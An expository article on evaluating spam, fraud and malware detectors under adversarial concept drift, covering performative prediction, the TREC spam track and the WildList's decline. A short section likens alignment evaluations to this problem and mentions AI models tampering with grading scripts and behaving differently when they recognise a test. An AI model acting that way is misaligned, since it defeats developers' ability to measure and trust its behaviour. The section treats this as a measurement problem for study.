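# Measurement under adversarial concept drift in spam, fraud and malware detection

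## What drift is, and why a target that reacts is harder to measure

Spam filters, card-fraud detectors and malware scanners all use features of a case (an email, a payment, an app) to classify it as bad or harmless. Many are machine-learning classifiers, which learn a rule from past cases whose correct class someone has already established. This correct class, called the ground truth, may come from a user's spam report, a cardholder's complaint or an analyst's verdict on a file. To measure a detector, testers run it on cases with known ground truth and count its mistakes.

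The count describes only the cases that were tested. People who rely on the detector want to know how it will do on next month's cases, and the old count is a good guide only if those cases resemble the tested ones. In these three fields they often don't, partly because spammers, fraudsters and malware authors make money when the detector is wrong. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) includes this contest in its definition of spam as unwanted communication meant to reach an indiscriminate target "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery".

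### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the features a detector observes, X, and the class it must predict, y. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, count any change in the joint distribution of X and y as concept drift. They reserve the term "real" drift for a change in p(y|X), the probability of the class given the features, which makes the old decision rule wrong. A change in p(X) alone alters the mix of inputs but leaves the old rule correct, though the detector may now see many cases that were rare in its training data and do worse on them.

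Their example is a person looking for an apartment who follows real-estate news. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, and articles about holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the site's writing style, the relevant articles stay relevant. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses, relevant articles make up a larger share of the news, but the reader's interests stay the same. When the reader buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwelling houses no longer are, so a filter that learned the earlier preference misclassifies both.

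The right repair depends on which kind of change has occurred. *What Changed?* (2026), a paper on telling these changes apart, recommends retraining when the relation has changed, and reweighting the old data or collecting more when only the inputs have. Retraining when only the inputs have changed wastes labeled cases and can make the classifier's probabilities less reliable.

### Drift with somebody behind it

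Much drift has causes unrelated to the detector and hurts it by accident. Buyers take up mobile wallets, people spend more before the holidays, and a new compiler leaves different patterns in every program it produces. Adversarial drift comes from people or systems responding to the detector or to the test.

A crude, hypothetical spam filter blocks any message containing the word "prize". Out of 10,000 messages, 1,000 are spam. The word appears in 800 of the spam messages and 90 of the legitimate ones, so the filter catches 800 of the 1,000. The senders notice that their mail isn't getting through and drop the word from 600 of those 800 messages. The same filter now catches only 200. The relation between the word and whether a message is spam has changed too. Among messages without the word, about 2% used to be spam (200 of 9,110), and now about 8% are (800 of 9,710).

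Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list the traits that distinguish adversarial drift, and the example has all of them. Only the malicious class changes. The change depends on which classifier the defender deployed, so if the filter had counted links, the senders would have cut the links and kept the word. The attacker also makes the change in order to make that classifier fail. They say the attacker usually starts by probing, which means submitting samples, seeing which ones the classifier passes as legitimate, and generating many variants of those. This requires no knowledge of how the classifier works internally. They also describe a worse case, in which the attacker knows enough about the legitimate samples to imitate them perfectly. Retraining doesn't help then, because no rule based on the existing features can separate the two classes,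 and the defender has to find new features to measure.

Researchers disagree about what to call this drift. Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012), in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, class the drift of spam and malware as "virtual" because the data vary while the concept stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use the same label for fraudsters' new tactics, but call a change in holiday spending habits "real". The "virtual" label has some merit, since a message offering a fake prize is spam whatever words it uses. But the crude filter checks only whether one word is present, and the probability of spam given that word's presence or absence has changed. Whether the relation between features and label drifts therefore depends on which features the detector uses.

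The malware data of Singh and colleagues bear this out. Malware authors fix bugs, add functions and switch compilers like any other programmers, but many also run their programs through a packer, a tool that encrypts or compresses the code so that each copy looks different to a scanner. Singh and colleagues stripped the packing from more than 3,500 samples of three malware families, spanning over five years, and looked at pairs of consecutive instructions in the code underneath. They found negligible drift, and a retrained classifier did hardly better than the original one. A scanner that read the packed files would have faced something new with nearly every copy. (They warn against extending the result to malware in general, which is fair, given three families and one type of feature.)

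### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. For the filter that blocks "prize", the numbers come out like this:

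| | Before the senders react | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked, of 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Legitimate mail blocked, of 9,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 90% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The false positive rate doesn't move. An operator who listens only for complaints about lost mail would notice nothing.

Precision has a further dependence that is easy to forget. It varies with the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and sees 100,000 cases. If 10% of them are bad, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 bad cases and 900 of the 90,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 91%. If 0.1% are bad, it flags 90 of the 100 bad cases and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, and precision is about 8%. In general, with recall R, false positive rate F and base rate b,

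precision = Rb / (Rb + F(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the harmless cases swamp everything. F1 goes down with precision, from about 0.90 to 0.15 in this example, with the same detector and the same tricks on the other side. (Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is worse still as a guide: at a base rate of 0.1%, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.)

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works through an example for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring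 about alarms well before the rate got that high.

A fall in F1 from one test set to the next may therefore mean that attackers have found a way around the detector, or only that the new set contains fewer bad cases. Recall and the false positive rate are easier to compare, because a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect them. But to estimate how many alarms will be worth opening, an operator also needs a realistic base rate, which test sets often lack. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) note in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that the chance of installing malware is usually much lower in practice than in malware-detection experiments.

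### Why old data answer a different question

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of a target that reacts. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank may charge an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts they are likely to default, which makes default more likely. Spam filtering has the opposite effect, since blocking a word makes spammers stop using it.

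Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map. Write θ for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once people act on that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is a number for how badly the model does on a case Z, and E stands for the average. What the user of a model experiences is its performative risk,

PR(θ) = E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

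A test on old data measures something else, which they call the decoupled risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E ℓ(Z; θ′), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here one model, θ, has shaped the data, and another, θ′, is scored on it. If testers had tried the "prize" filter on mail from before its deployment, they would have measured a recall of 80%. In use, after the senders reacted, recall was 20%. The 80% correctly estimates recall on the old mail, but that quantity stopped being relevant when the filter went live. Testing on a hundred times more old mail would have made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

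The standard response to drift is to retrain repeatedly on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this converges to a stable model, meaning one that is already the best choice for the data it induces. Let ε measure how far the distribution moves for a given change in the model, β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Repeated retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1. A different model might still do better overall by inducing an easier set of cases.

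Spam seems to be a poor fit for the condition on ε, because blocking one more word is a small change to a filter but may lead senders to rewrite a whole campaign. The theory also assumes that the same model, deployed at two different times, induces the same distribution both times. This assumption fits adversaries poorly, because a filter that went out of use and came back five years later would meet senders who already knew how to get past it. The framework therefore gives a clear reason to distrust a score from old data, but a tester still has to measure how large the error is.

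### How a score stops being true

A detector's score can be inaccurate because the target changes, because the test becomes known, or because the detector's actions change which outcomes are recorded.

Some common test methods assume there is no drift, whether ordinary or adversarial. In tenfold cross-validation, testers shuffle all their cases into ten parts, train on nine, test on the remaining one and rotate, so the detector often learns from cases newer than those it is tested on. Cormack points out that this assumes the characteristics of spam stay constant over time. He doesn't reject such results, since every experiment simplifies something, but he wants other experiments to measure the assumption's effect. One remedy is a time-ordered test, in which all the training data are older than all the test data. Even with recent data, testers often have to wait for the correct answers. Kalný,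 Jureček and Stamp (2026) note in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* that ground truth in malware detection often arrives with significant delay. In credit scoring, testers have to wait out the year to check a prediction about bankruptcy within one year. Drift can continue during these delays.

A test can also become less reliable even if the target doesn't change. Arp and colleagues observe that as researchers get to know a public dataset, they develop methods that draw on knowledge of its test portion. This can happen without cheating, because researchers read which features worked on the dataset, start from those, and publish what scores well. Over the years the detectors fit the test better, and their scores rise faster than the protection they provide. Arp and colleagues advise adding experiments on more recent data from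 the same field. In 30 papers from leading security conferences, they found some form of "data snooping", the use of information a detector wouldn't have in practice, at least partly present in 73%. That figure also covers cruder errors, such as mixing future samples into the training data, so the share due to familiar datasets alone is unknown.

The last problem is that a model's decisions can determine which outcomes get recorded. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a toy example. A lender has two groups of applicants, one nine times the size of the other, and everybody in both would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter, and raising it above zero lifts the small group's score and lowers the large group's. Once the parameter is above zero,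 only the small group gets loans. They all repay, and retraining on those repayments pushes the parameter to its maximum. Complete records would have pushed it to zero. Nobody in this example reacts to the model or tries to fool it, but the model performs well only on the records that its own decisions selected. *An overview of concept drift applications* (Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama) describes the same problem in adaptive systems more generally, such as a recommender that makes popular items more popular and then learns from the result. Using newer data doesn't fix this if the data come from the same filtered records.

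### The same question for AI models

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. A tester might give a language model a programming task that it could pass by tampering with the grading script, and count how often it tampers. A capability test would measure whether the model can write the program. In an alignment evaluation, the test plays the role of the spam filter, and the model plays the role of the mail. Developers replace the model with a more capable one every few months, and they may train the new one on failures the last evaluation found, so the behavior the test has to catch changes partly in response to the test. Published test questions can end up in the training data. A more capable model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Training and selection can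 produce all of these changes without any intent on the model's part. A developer with a good alignment score for last year's model is therefore in much the same position as a bank with a good score for last year's fraud detector, except that cardholders eventually complain about charges they didn't make, and a model's hidden misbehavior may never produce a complaint.

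## Spam: the TREC trials that replayed mail in order of arrival, 2005 to 2007

A time-ordered test of a spam filter requires a long stretch of somebody's real mail and a correct label, spam or not spam, for every message. Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam, of the University of Waterloo, obtained both from one person, whom they call X. X received 49,086 messages between August 2003 and March 2004, and 82% were spam. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, they replayed this mail in order of arrival to eleven variants of six open-source filters.

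One variant was SpamAssassin, a popular filter, with its learning component switched off, leaving a fixed set of hand-written rules. Over the eight months, the share of spam that these rules missed rose from about 7.7% to 11.4%. Since the rules stayed the same, the spam must have changed. Bursts of viruses and bounced mail caused spikes in the misses, but both came early in the period and can't explain a rise. The study doesn't show whether spammers were responding to SpamAssassin, which anyone could download and test messages on, or had other reasons. None of the learning filters got worse. Most were given correct answers as they went, but two SpamAssassin variants learned from the program's own verdicts, and they too missed less spam at the end than at the start.

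SpamAssassin missed much less spam when it received a user's corrections. With rules, learning and full correction together, it missed 1.5% of the spam and lost 6 of 9,038 legitimate messages. In its default setup, where it trains itself without a user's corrections, it missed 7.5% of the spam. A test result for a learning filter therefore means little unless the tester reports how many corrections the filter received, and when.

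Cormack and Lynam also explain what goes wrong when testers shuffle the mail. Suppose five nearly identical spam messages arrive within a short time. In real use, the first may get past the filter, which then learns from it and catches the other four. In tenfold cross-validation, the training set almost certainly contains some of the five already, so the test hardly measures the filter's ability to recognize the first of a kind, which matters a great deal because spam keeps changing.

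### The replay, step by step

This study became the model for the Spam Track, a trial open to any research group at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST hosts every year. Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines*, set out the procedure:

1. An assessor puts a collection of mail in order of arrival and records the correct class of each message, spam or "ham" (legitimate mail).
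2. The test program starts the filter and hands it the oldest message.
3. The filter returns a verdict and a score, which is higher the more likely the message is to be spam.
4. The program records both and then reveals the correct answer, from which the filter can learn.
5. The program hands over the next message, and so on to the end.

A filter never learned from a message newer than the one it was classifying. It had no network access during the run, which kept the test repeatable but ruled out live blacklists of known spam sources.

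X had reported SpamAssassin's mistakes while reading the mail, but those reports were not accurate enough to serve as ground truth because they left 421 spam messages marked as legitimate. A filter that correctly blocked those messages would have appeared to lose 421 legitimate ones, when the best filters really lost fewer than ten. So Cormack and Lynam ran several filters over the mail, had X recheck every message on which a filter disagreed with the record, and repeated this until nothing changed. This process could not catch a message that X and every filter had misjudged in the same way, though Cormack and Lynam found no such errors on later inspection.

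### Measuring two kinds of mistake

TREC reported the share of good mail, or ham, that a filter blocks (hm%, the false positive rate) and the share of spam that it lets through (sm%, which is 100% minus recall). Both can be compared from year to year, even though spam rose from 82% of X's mail in the first study to 95% in the 2007 round. But changing a filter's blocking threshold can improve one figure at the expense of the other, so the organizers added summary measures. They used three in 2005, the simplest of which was the share of spam that a filter lets through when its threshold is set to block 0.1% of ham.

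The logistic average misclassification rate, lam%, combines the two error rates:

lam% = logit⁻¹( (logit(hm%) + logit(sm%)) / 2 ), where logit(x) = log( x / (100% − x) ).

Lam% converts each error rate to odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back to a percentage. For a filter that loses 0.1% of good mail and misses 2% of spam, the odds are 0.001001 and 0.020408. The square root of their product is 0.00452, which gives a lam% of about 0.45%. Halving either error rate lowers lam% to about 0.32%.

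The measure treats the two kinds of error alike, which is also its weakness. A filter that loses 2% of good mail and misses 0.1% of spam gets the same 0.45%, though hardly anyone would want to use it.

The third measure, 1-ROCA%, is calculated from the filter's scores, not its verdicts. It is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. At 0.02%, a filter puts about one such pair in 5,000 in the wrong order. ROCA is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the two error rates trade off as the threshold changes. Because the measure doesn't depend on any particular threshold, a filter can do well on it even if its threshold is badly chosen.

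Rankings by lam% and by 1-ROCA% can disagree. Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, compared the best filter from each organization on the public mail. Bogofilter, an open-source program, missed over 10% of the spam but came first on lam%, with 0.30%, because it lost only 0.01% of good mail. It came fifth on 1-ROCA%. The filter from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia came first on 1-ROCA%, losing 0.23% of good mail and missing 0.95% of the spam.

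### Sending the filter to the mail

Capturing all the mail a person receives is easy, but publishing it would expose that person and everyone who writes to them. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes a solution in which participants submitted their filters as working programs, and the owners of the private mail ran them and returned only the results. According to Voorhees's *Overview of TREC 2007*, NIST removed all signs of who had written each filter before passing it to Waterloo for that year's private runs. This was a sensible precaution because Waterloo had also entered filters.

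Developers never saw the private mail, so they couldn't tune a filter to it, and the collections stayed usable for later filters. But outsiders had to trust the owners' answers and couldn't study the messages that a filter got wrong.

For the public tests, the organizers released mail only after the deadline for submitting filters. In 2006 and 2007, they released it one day after. The 2005 public collection was partly artificial. Most of its legitimate messages came from the energy company Enron and dated from 2001 and 2002. US regulators had published them. The organizers added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005 and rewrote their headers so that they seemed to have reached Enron in the earlier period. They expected the filters to behave oddly on this mixture, but results on the public and private collections differed no more than results on the private collections differed from one another.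 The 2007 public collection didn't need altered headers, because all its mail had reached one server in the same three months.

### The first two rounds

Twelve groups submitted 44 filters in 2005, and the organizers added nine variants of open-source filters. Cormack's summary for the magazine Virus Bulletin lists four test collections, with 318,482 messages in total. These are one public collection of 92,189 messages and the private mail of three people, including X's original 49,086 messages. The track overview by Cormack and Lynam lists eight collections because it also includes four random subsets of the public collection, with half or a quarter of its ham or its spam, which the organizers made to test different base rates.

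The Slovenian winner used data compression. Roughly, such a filter builds one compression model from past spam and another from past legitimate mail, then assigns a new message to the class whose model compresses it better. The winner clearly beat the "Bayesian" filters then in common use, which add up evidence from individual words.

Nine groups took part in 2006, with four new collections: English and Chinese public mail, and newer mail from X and from another of the 2005 volunteers. Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, concluded that the new mail was no harder than the old and that spammers "have not defeated content-based filters". Results for the compression method partly support this. The Slovenian institute's leading entry had a 1-ROCA% of 0.069% on X's mail in 2005, and its entry a year later had 0.081% on X's newer mail. On the other volunteer's mail the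 figure fell from 0.285% to 0.163%. But these filters learned from every message, so a stable score means that their learning kept pace with the spam. A filter that doesn't learn can fall behind within months, as SpamAssassin's fixed rules already had.

### What missing answers cost

The standard test corrected the filter after every message, which no real user does. The 2006 round therefore added a test with delayed feedback, in which corrections arrived in batches after an average of 500 to 1,000 further messages, to imitate somebody who reads mail every few days. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* reports that, over all four collections, the delay worsened the 1-ROCA% of the best filter from 0.030% to 0.191%. A filter from Tufts University overtook it, worsening only from 0.037% to 0.108%. Someone who relied on the ranking under immediate feedback would have chosen the worse of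 these two filters for a user who reports errors late.

The 2007 round had four modes, which Cormack (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*, describes:

- **Immediate.** The filter gets every answer at once, as from an ideal user.
- **Delayed.** The filter gets answers for an opening stretch of mail and none afterwards. This models a user who reports errors very late or stops reporting them.
- **Partial.** The filter judges everybody's mail but gets answers only for some recipients. This models a mail server on which many users never report anything.
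- **Active.** The filter can ask for the answer to a message it has just judged, up to a quota. This models a user who will answer a limited number of questions.

Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, give the numbers of answers: the first 10,000 of 75,419 messages in the delayed mode, and 30,388 messages to a single recipient in the partial mode. The quota in the active mode was 1,000. The results in NIST's *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008) allow a comparison of two filters across all four modes, one from Waterloo and one from South China University of Technology:

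| Answers available to the filter | 1-ROCA%, Waterloo | 1-ROCA%, South China |
|---|---|---|
| All 75,419 (immediate) | 0.0077 | 0.0121 |
| The first 10,000 (delayed) | 0.0207 | 0.0342 |
| 30,388 for one recipient (partial) | 0.1087 | 0.0719 |
| Up to 1,000 (active) | 0.1193 | 0.0533 |

Filters did two to five times worse in the partial mode than in the delayed mode, even though the partial mode supplied three times as many answers. A year earlier, Cormack had decided against a test with incomplete answers, arguing that leaving some out would just amount to a smaller training set. The 2007 figures don't support this. Ten thousand answers about everybody's mail were more useful than thirty thousand about one person's, probably because one person's mail is a poor guide to what other people consider legitimate.

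Still, a filter can perform well with relatively few answers if they are well chosen. The top filter in the active mode, again from Tufts, scored 0.0144% with at most 1,000 answers, compared with 0.0103% when it got all of them. The best methods requested answers for messages whose scores lay close to the threshold, where the classification was least certain. A filter with no strategy for choosing messages got the answers to the first 1,000.

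The cost of going without answers also depended on the mail. Another Waterloo filter had the best score on the public mail in both the immediate and the delayed mode, 0.0055% and 0.0086%. On X's mail it went from 0.0076% to 0.0787%, a tenfold increase. In both cases the filter had answers for about an eighth of the messages, but X's mail covered seven months and the public mail three. Drift over the longer period might explain the gap, or X's mail may simply have been more varied. Cormack saw no substantial worsening as the time since the last answer grew. His curves are cumulative, however, so they average late errors with early ones and would be slow to show a decline. (Card issuers face a harsher version of this problem, since they may wait weeks for a correct answer.)

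### Recorded spammers can't respond

Spammers had written all of this mail before the test began, so none of them could react to the filter under test. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, a replay measures decoupled risk, because older filters shaped the mail. Replaying the mail in order of arrival keeps the filter from learning from later messages, but the spammers who wrote those messages had never encountered it either.

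How well a replay predicts a filter's performance depends on how many people will use the filter. Cormack restricts his survey mainly to the incremental effects of deploying a filter, and notes that a filter's market share will influence the design of spam. If one more person installs an obscure program, no spammer will notice, and a replay of that person's mail should measure the filter's performance fairly accurately. If a large mail provider installs the same program for all its customers, spammers have a strong reason to rewrite their messages, and the replay will probably overstate its performance.

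Replaying recorded mail may also favor new methods. The recorded spam had to get past the filters of its day, but no spammer had yet adapted to a new method. A new technique won in each of the three years: compression in 2005, a filter that looked at pairs of nearby words in 2006, and two standard machine-learning methods (support vector machines and logistic regression) working on short strings of characters in 2007. Cormack treats this as progress, and much of it surely was. The Slovenian institute's compression filter also scored 0.040% on X's mail in 2007, better than in either earlier year. But spammers had little reason to work against compression unless many people were using it, so its good scores don't show how well it would have worked as the standard filter. One way to find out is a different kind of experiment, in which testers act as spammers and write messages to get past the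 filter.

### Tests on live mail

The organizers knew that testing filters on recorded mail had limits. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) described plans for a "Live Spam Challenge" in August 2007, in which filters would compete for 24 hours on mail as it arrived, with simulated user feedback. The messages would include full delivery information so that nearly every type of filter could take part. TREC ended its spam track after the 2007 round.

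Virus Bulletin, which also certifies security products, has regularly tested filters on incoming mail since about 2009. Its *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) completed the seventh year of these tests. Unlike TREC, Virus Bulletin sets an explicit penalty for losing good mail. Under the rule in its *VBSpam comparative review September 2015* (2015), the final score was the percentage of spam caught minus five times a weighted false positive rate, and a product needed at least 98 for an award. The two filters that were equal on lam% score differently under this rule. With the plain false positive rate in place of the weighted one, the filter that loses 0.1% of good mail and misses 2% of spam gets 98 − 0.5 = 97.5 and narrowly fails, while the filter that loses 2% of good mail and misses 0.1% of spam gets 99.9 − 10 = 89.9.

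Spammers can't react to a filter that is tested on replayed mail. Live mail partly fixes this, because spammers who adapt to a widely used commercial product will send their adapted messages to the test addresses too. But testers using live mail can't rerun an old filter on new mail, or a new one on old mail, under identical conditions. Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that catch rates had declined earlier that year and then recovered. The cause could have been harder spam, slower updates or a change in the mail supply. A fixed filter in the same test, like the SpamAssassin rules in the study of X's mail, would have helped to separate these causes.

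The leading products now score so close together that the tests can't easily distinguish them. In its March test, Virus Bulletin (2026) gave scores to three decimal places because so many were just below 100%. In June, one product from the security company Bitdefender caught 99.982% of spam with no false positives (Virus Bulletin, 2026). The published results are also selective. Răileanu and Luca (2026) note in *VBSpam email security comparative review* that half of the products they tested that quarter were tested privately, with nothing published. Vendors who expect a poor result have an obvious reason to choose this. The test still separates weaker filters from strong ones. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), the open-source filter Rspamd caught 91.003% of spam and a commercial product caught 99.962%.

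Such averages understate the importance of the few messages that get through. Răileanu and Luca observe that email threats increasingly hide behind ordinary business workflows. The March 2026 test included a phishing message disguised as a notification from Jira, a project management program, and another attack that inserted its content into an otherwise trustworthy newsletter. Both come close to the worst case described by Sethi and Kantardzic, in which an attacker imitates legitimate samples perfectly. A filter trained on the vocabulary of the crude advertising spam of 2007 would detect few signs of spam in either message.

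### The old collections today

The TREC mail is still in circulation. Baselight's *Emails For Spam Or Ham Classification (Trec 2007)*, an entry in an online data catalogue, offers a copy of the 2007 public collection from the data-sharing site Kaggle, with the correct spam and non-spam labels. Cormack and Lynam had released the collection for research under a usage agreement and did not permit others to republish it. They had considered another round of blind testing with the 2005 collection before making it generally available.

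The copy includes the original messages and a simplified file that has only the label and text of each message, without dates, senders or recipients. Someone with only the simplified file can train a classifier, shuffle the messages and report a high score, but can't reliably rebuild the test that the collection was made for. With the full messages, a researcher can still compare two learning methods fairly, or measure how much worse each performs when the correct labels arrive late. Neither version can be used to measure how well a filter would protect a mailbox in 2026.

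## Antivirus testing: how the WildList went out of date and what replaced it

Antivirus testers tried to keep their test data from going stale by drawing on the WildList, which volunteers revised every month. Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the list in about 1993 to find out which viruses were infecting people. Researchers had collected thousands of viruses by then, but few seemed to be infecting anybody. Bontchev, in *The WildList—Still Useful?*, describes how this one-man experiment grew within six years into an organization with a board of directors and reporters all over the world. A reporter who learned of an infection sent in a sample of the virus. Once two independent reporters had sent in the same virus, it went into the main part of the list.

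Testers had good reason to adopt the WildList, because a test on every known virus rewards a product for recognizing thousands that no customer will ever encounter. By the late 1990s most well-known testing bodies were using the list, and some used nothing else. Virus Bulletin based its VB100 certificate, established in 1998, on it. *VB100 Procedures* required a product to detect every sample on the latest list and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files. Testers ran the product at three points during the test period, and it failed if it missed a single sample at any of them.

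### What the reporters didn't report

Bontchev was a WildList reporter and thought that the list missed most infections. One virus, W97M/Groov.A, uploaded a file to his company's server each time it replicated. He concluded from several hundred thousand uploads that it had infected tens of thousands of machines. Over the same period, the company received only two reports of it that included the sample the WildList required. Groov still got onto the list, but at that reporting rate a virus with a few thousand victims might never have.

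The gaps weren't random either. Users mostly contacted an antivirus company when its product had trouble with a virus. Alan Solomon, another antivirus developer, demonstrated this with Cascade, a virus that hardly anyone reported any more and that some people thought extinct. He released a version of his product that couldn't remove it, and reports came pouring in. A virus could therefore disappear from the list because products dealt with it well, even though it was still spreading. (A lender who sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted has a similar problem.)

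Vendors employed many of the reporters, which may have introduced another bias. The editor of Virus Bulletin knew of hundreds of sites infected with a virus called ColdApe, yet no other reporter had mentioned it after nearly 15 weeks. Bontchev suspected that some vendors avoided reporting viruses that their current product didn't detect. He also noticed that some virus writers had begun trying to get their viruses onto the list for recognition, so the list was slightly influencing what it recorded.

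### The figures from 2007

By mid-2007 AV-Test, a German testing company, was receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month, up from about 10,000 at the end of 2004. Two of its staff, Marx and Dessmann (2007), compared this intake with the WildList's records in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*. Between October 1995 and May 2007 the list had gained an average of 13 entries a month. The monthly average peaked at 36 in 2005, then fell to 26 in 2006 and 20 in early 2007, when AV-Test's intake was growing fastest.

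The comparison is a little unfair because the two figures count different things. A malware author can turn one program into thousands of different files by repacking it, and Marx and Dessmann acknowledge there were far fewer malware families than files. Even so, they would have expected about 100 to 1,000 new entries a month, 5 to 50 times the actual figure for 2007.

Few people were sending reports to the WildList. The May 2007 list named 84 reporters, but only 11 had reported anything. In October 1995, nine of the 33 reporters had. Reporters had to wait for a form and return it quickly, and nobody could stand in for a reporter who was ill or on holiday.

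The list was also slow. It usually came out about 40 days after the end of the month it covered, so its contents were 40 to 70 days old on release. Many testers used a list from three months earlier to give vendors time to add detection for everything on it. A sample could therefore be five months old before any product was tested on it, at a time when most antivirus products were updating themselves every few hours.

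### A definition that had aged

All of these faults had practical remedies, such as a web form, more reporters and faster publication, but none would have fixed the list's definition of what belonged on it. The WildList covered only programs that replicate themselves: viruses, which infect other files, and worms, which spread across networks. It later added some bots, provided they could spread unaided. This definition was sensible in 1993, but by 2007 most malware authors were after money. Worms mostly cause damage, so these authors had moved to trojans, which can make money by stealing banking passwords, for example. Trojans don't replicate, and criminals distribute them through websites, spam and downloads.

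Marx and Dessmann cite figures from the vendor Panda Software for the first half of 2007, in which trojans made up 83% of newly discovered malware and worms 8%. They also examined Microsoft's lists of common threats. Only one of the ten threats that its desktop products blocked most often could ever have qualified for the WildList. Three of the ten that its removal tool found most often on users' machines could have. Eight of the ten threats in the email ranking were eligible, but most of those were old worms that even an outdated scanner would stop.

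So a product could detect every sample on the list and still miss most new malware. Publishing the list two days after the end of the month would not have changed that. Marx and Dessmann point out that the falling number of additions accurately reflected the decline of self-replicating malware. The reporters were tracking this type of malware, which was a shrinking part of the problem.

Widening the definition would have made the delays more serious. A worm spreads unaided and may circulate for years, so a list of worms stays useful for a while. But criminals often used a trojan for one attack and then replaced it, so most of the trojans on a list that appeared 40 days late would no longer have been in circulation.

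### The case for keeping it

In *The wild WildList*, Landesman (2007) conceded that the list left out most types of malware, that the two-reporter rule could keep local outbreaks off it, and that reporters sent in too many viruses their competitors missed and too few that were easy to handle. She defended the list because it gave vendors a definite standard to meet, which she credited with improving detection across the industry, and because it gave the public a measure of trust. Criminals had begun selling fake antivirus programs that "found" infections on clean computers and charged for removing them. Ordinary users couldn't tell these from real products on their own, but they could look for a widely accepted certificate.

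Her point about trust is a good one, because a fake scanner detects little or nothing, so even a list of five-month-old worms will expose it. A test can therefore identify fake scanners even when it is too out of date to rank genuine ones.

But the same reasoning limits what a pass could show about a genuine product. One standard objection to WildList testing, listed by Harley and Lee, is that participants had access to the samples the test was based on. A vendor with those samples and weeks to prepare could write a signature (a pattern that matches one known program) for each of them. Passing then showed that the vendor belonged to the industry's sharing network and had prepared for the test.

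eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products still failed to earn the VB100 certificate in a round on Windows Vista Service Pack 1, including products from respected vendors such as McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro. One miss or one false alarm was enough to fail, so these results don't show that the test was demanding in any useful sense. An eWeek columnist complained that the one miss might be a Windows 95 virus that almost certainly couldn't run on the systems under test.

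At least one unbiased certification, VB100, has outlasted the WildList, although Landesman also warned that such certification would disappear along with the list.

### VB100 without the WildList

Virus Bulletin changed its *VB100 Methodology* in several steps. Version 1.1 replaced the all-or-nothing rule with an allowance of 0.5% of the malware, or about 12 to 16 misses. It also added a "Diversity Test" on a much wider range of malware, which had no effect on certification. Version 1.2 still used the whole WildList for certification, with a newer collection called the Real-Time Threat List as a fallback if a problem with the WildList arose. Version 1.3 dropped the WildList in favour of Virus Bulletin's own sets of malware "recently observed in the wild". Version 1.4 dropped the Diversity Test and introduced grades.

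| VB100 rules | Malware that counted | Lowest detection rate for a pass | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older procedures | WildList | 100% | 0 |
| Versions 1.1 and 1.2 | WildList | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| Version 1.3 | 1,000 to 2,000 recent samples | 99.5% | 0.05% |
| Version 1.4 | 1,000 to 2,000 recent samples | 75% | 0.05% |
| Current rules | Recent samples, new for each test | 75% | 0.05% |

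The drop in the required detection rate from 99.5% to 75% appears to make the test much easier to pass. Emsisoft, an antivirus vendor, reports that its product missed 14 of 1,977 malware samples (0.7%) in a June 2026 test and got a Grade A. It would have failed under version 1.3, which allowed nine misses in a set of that size. Under the current rules, a product could miss 494 and still pass.

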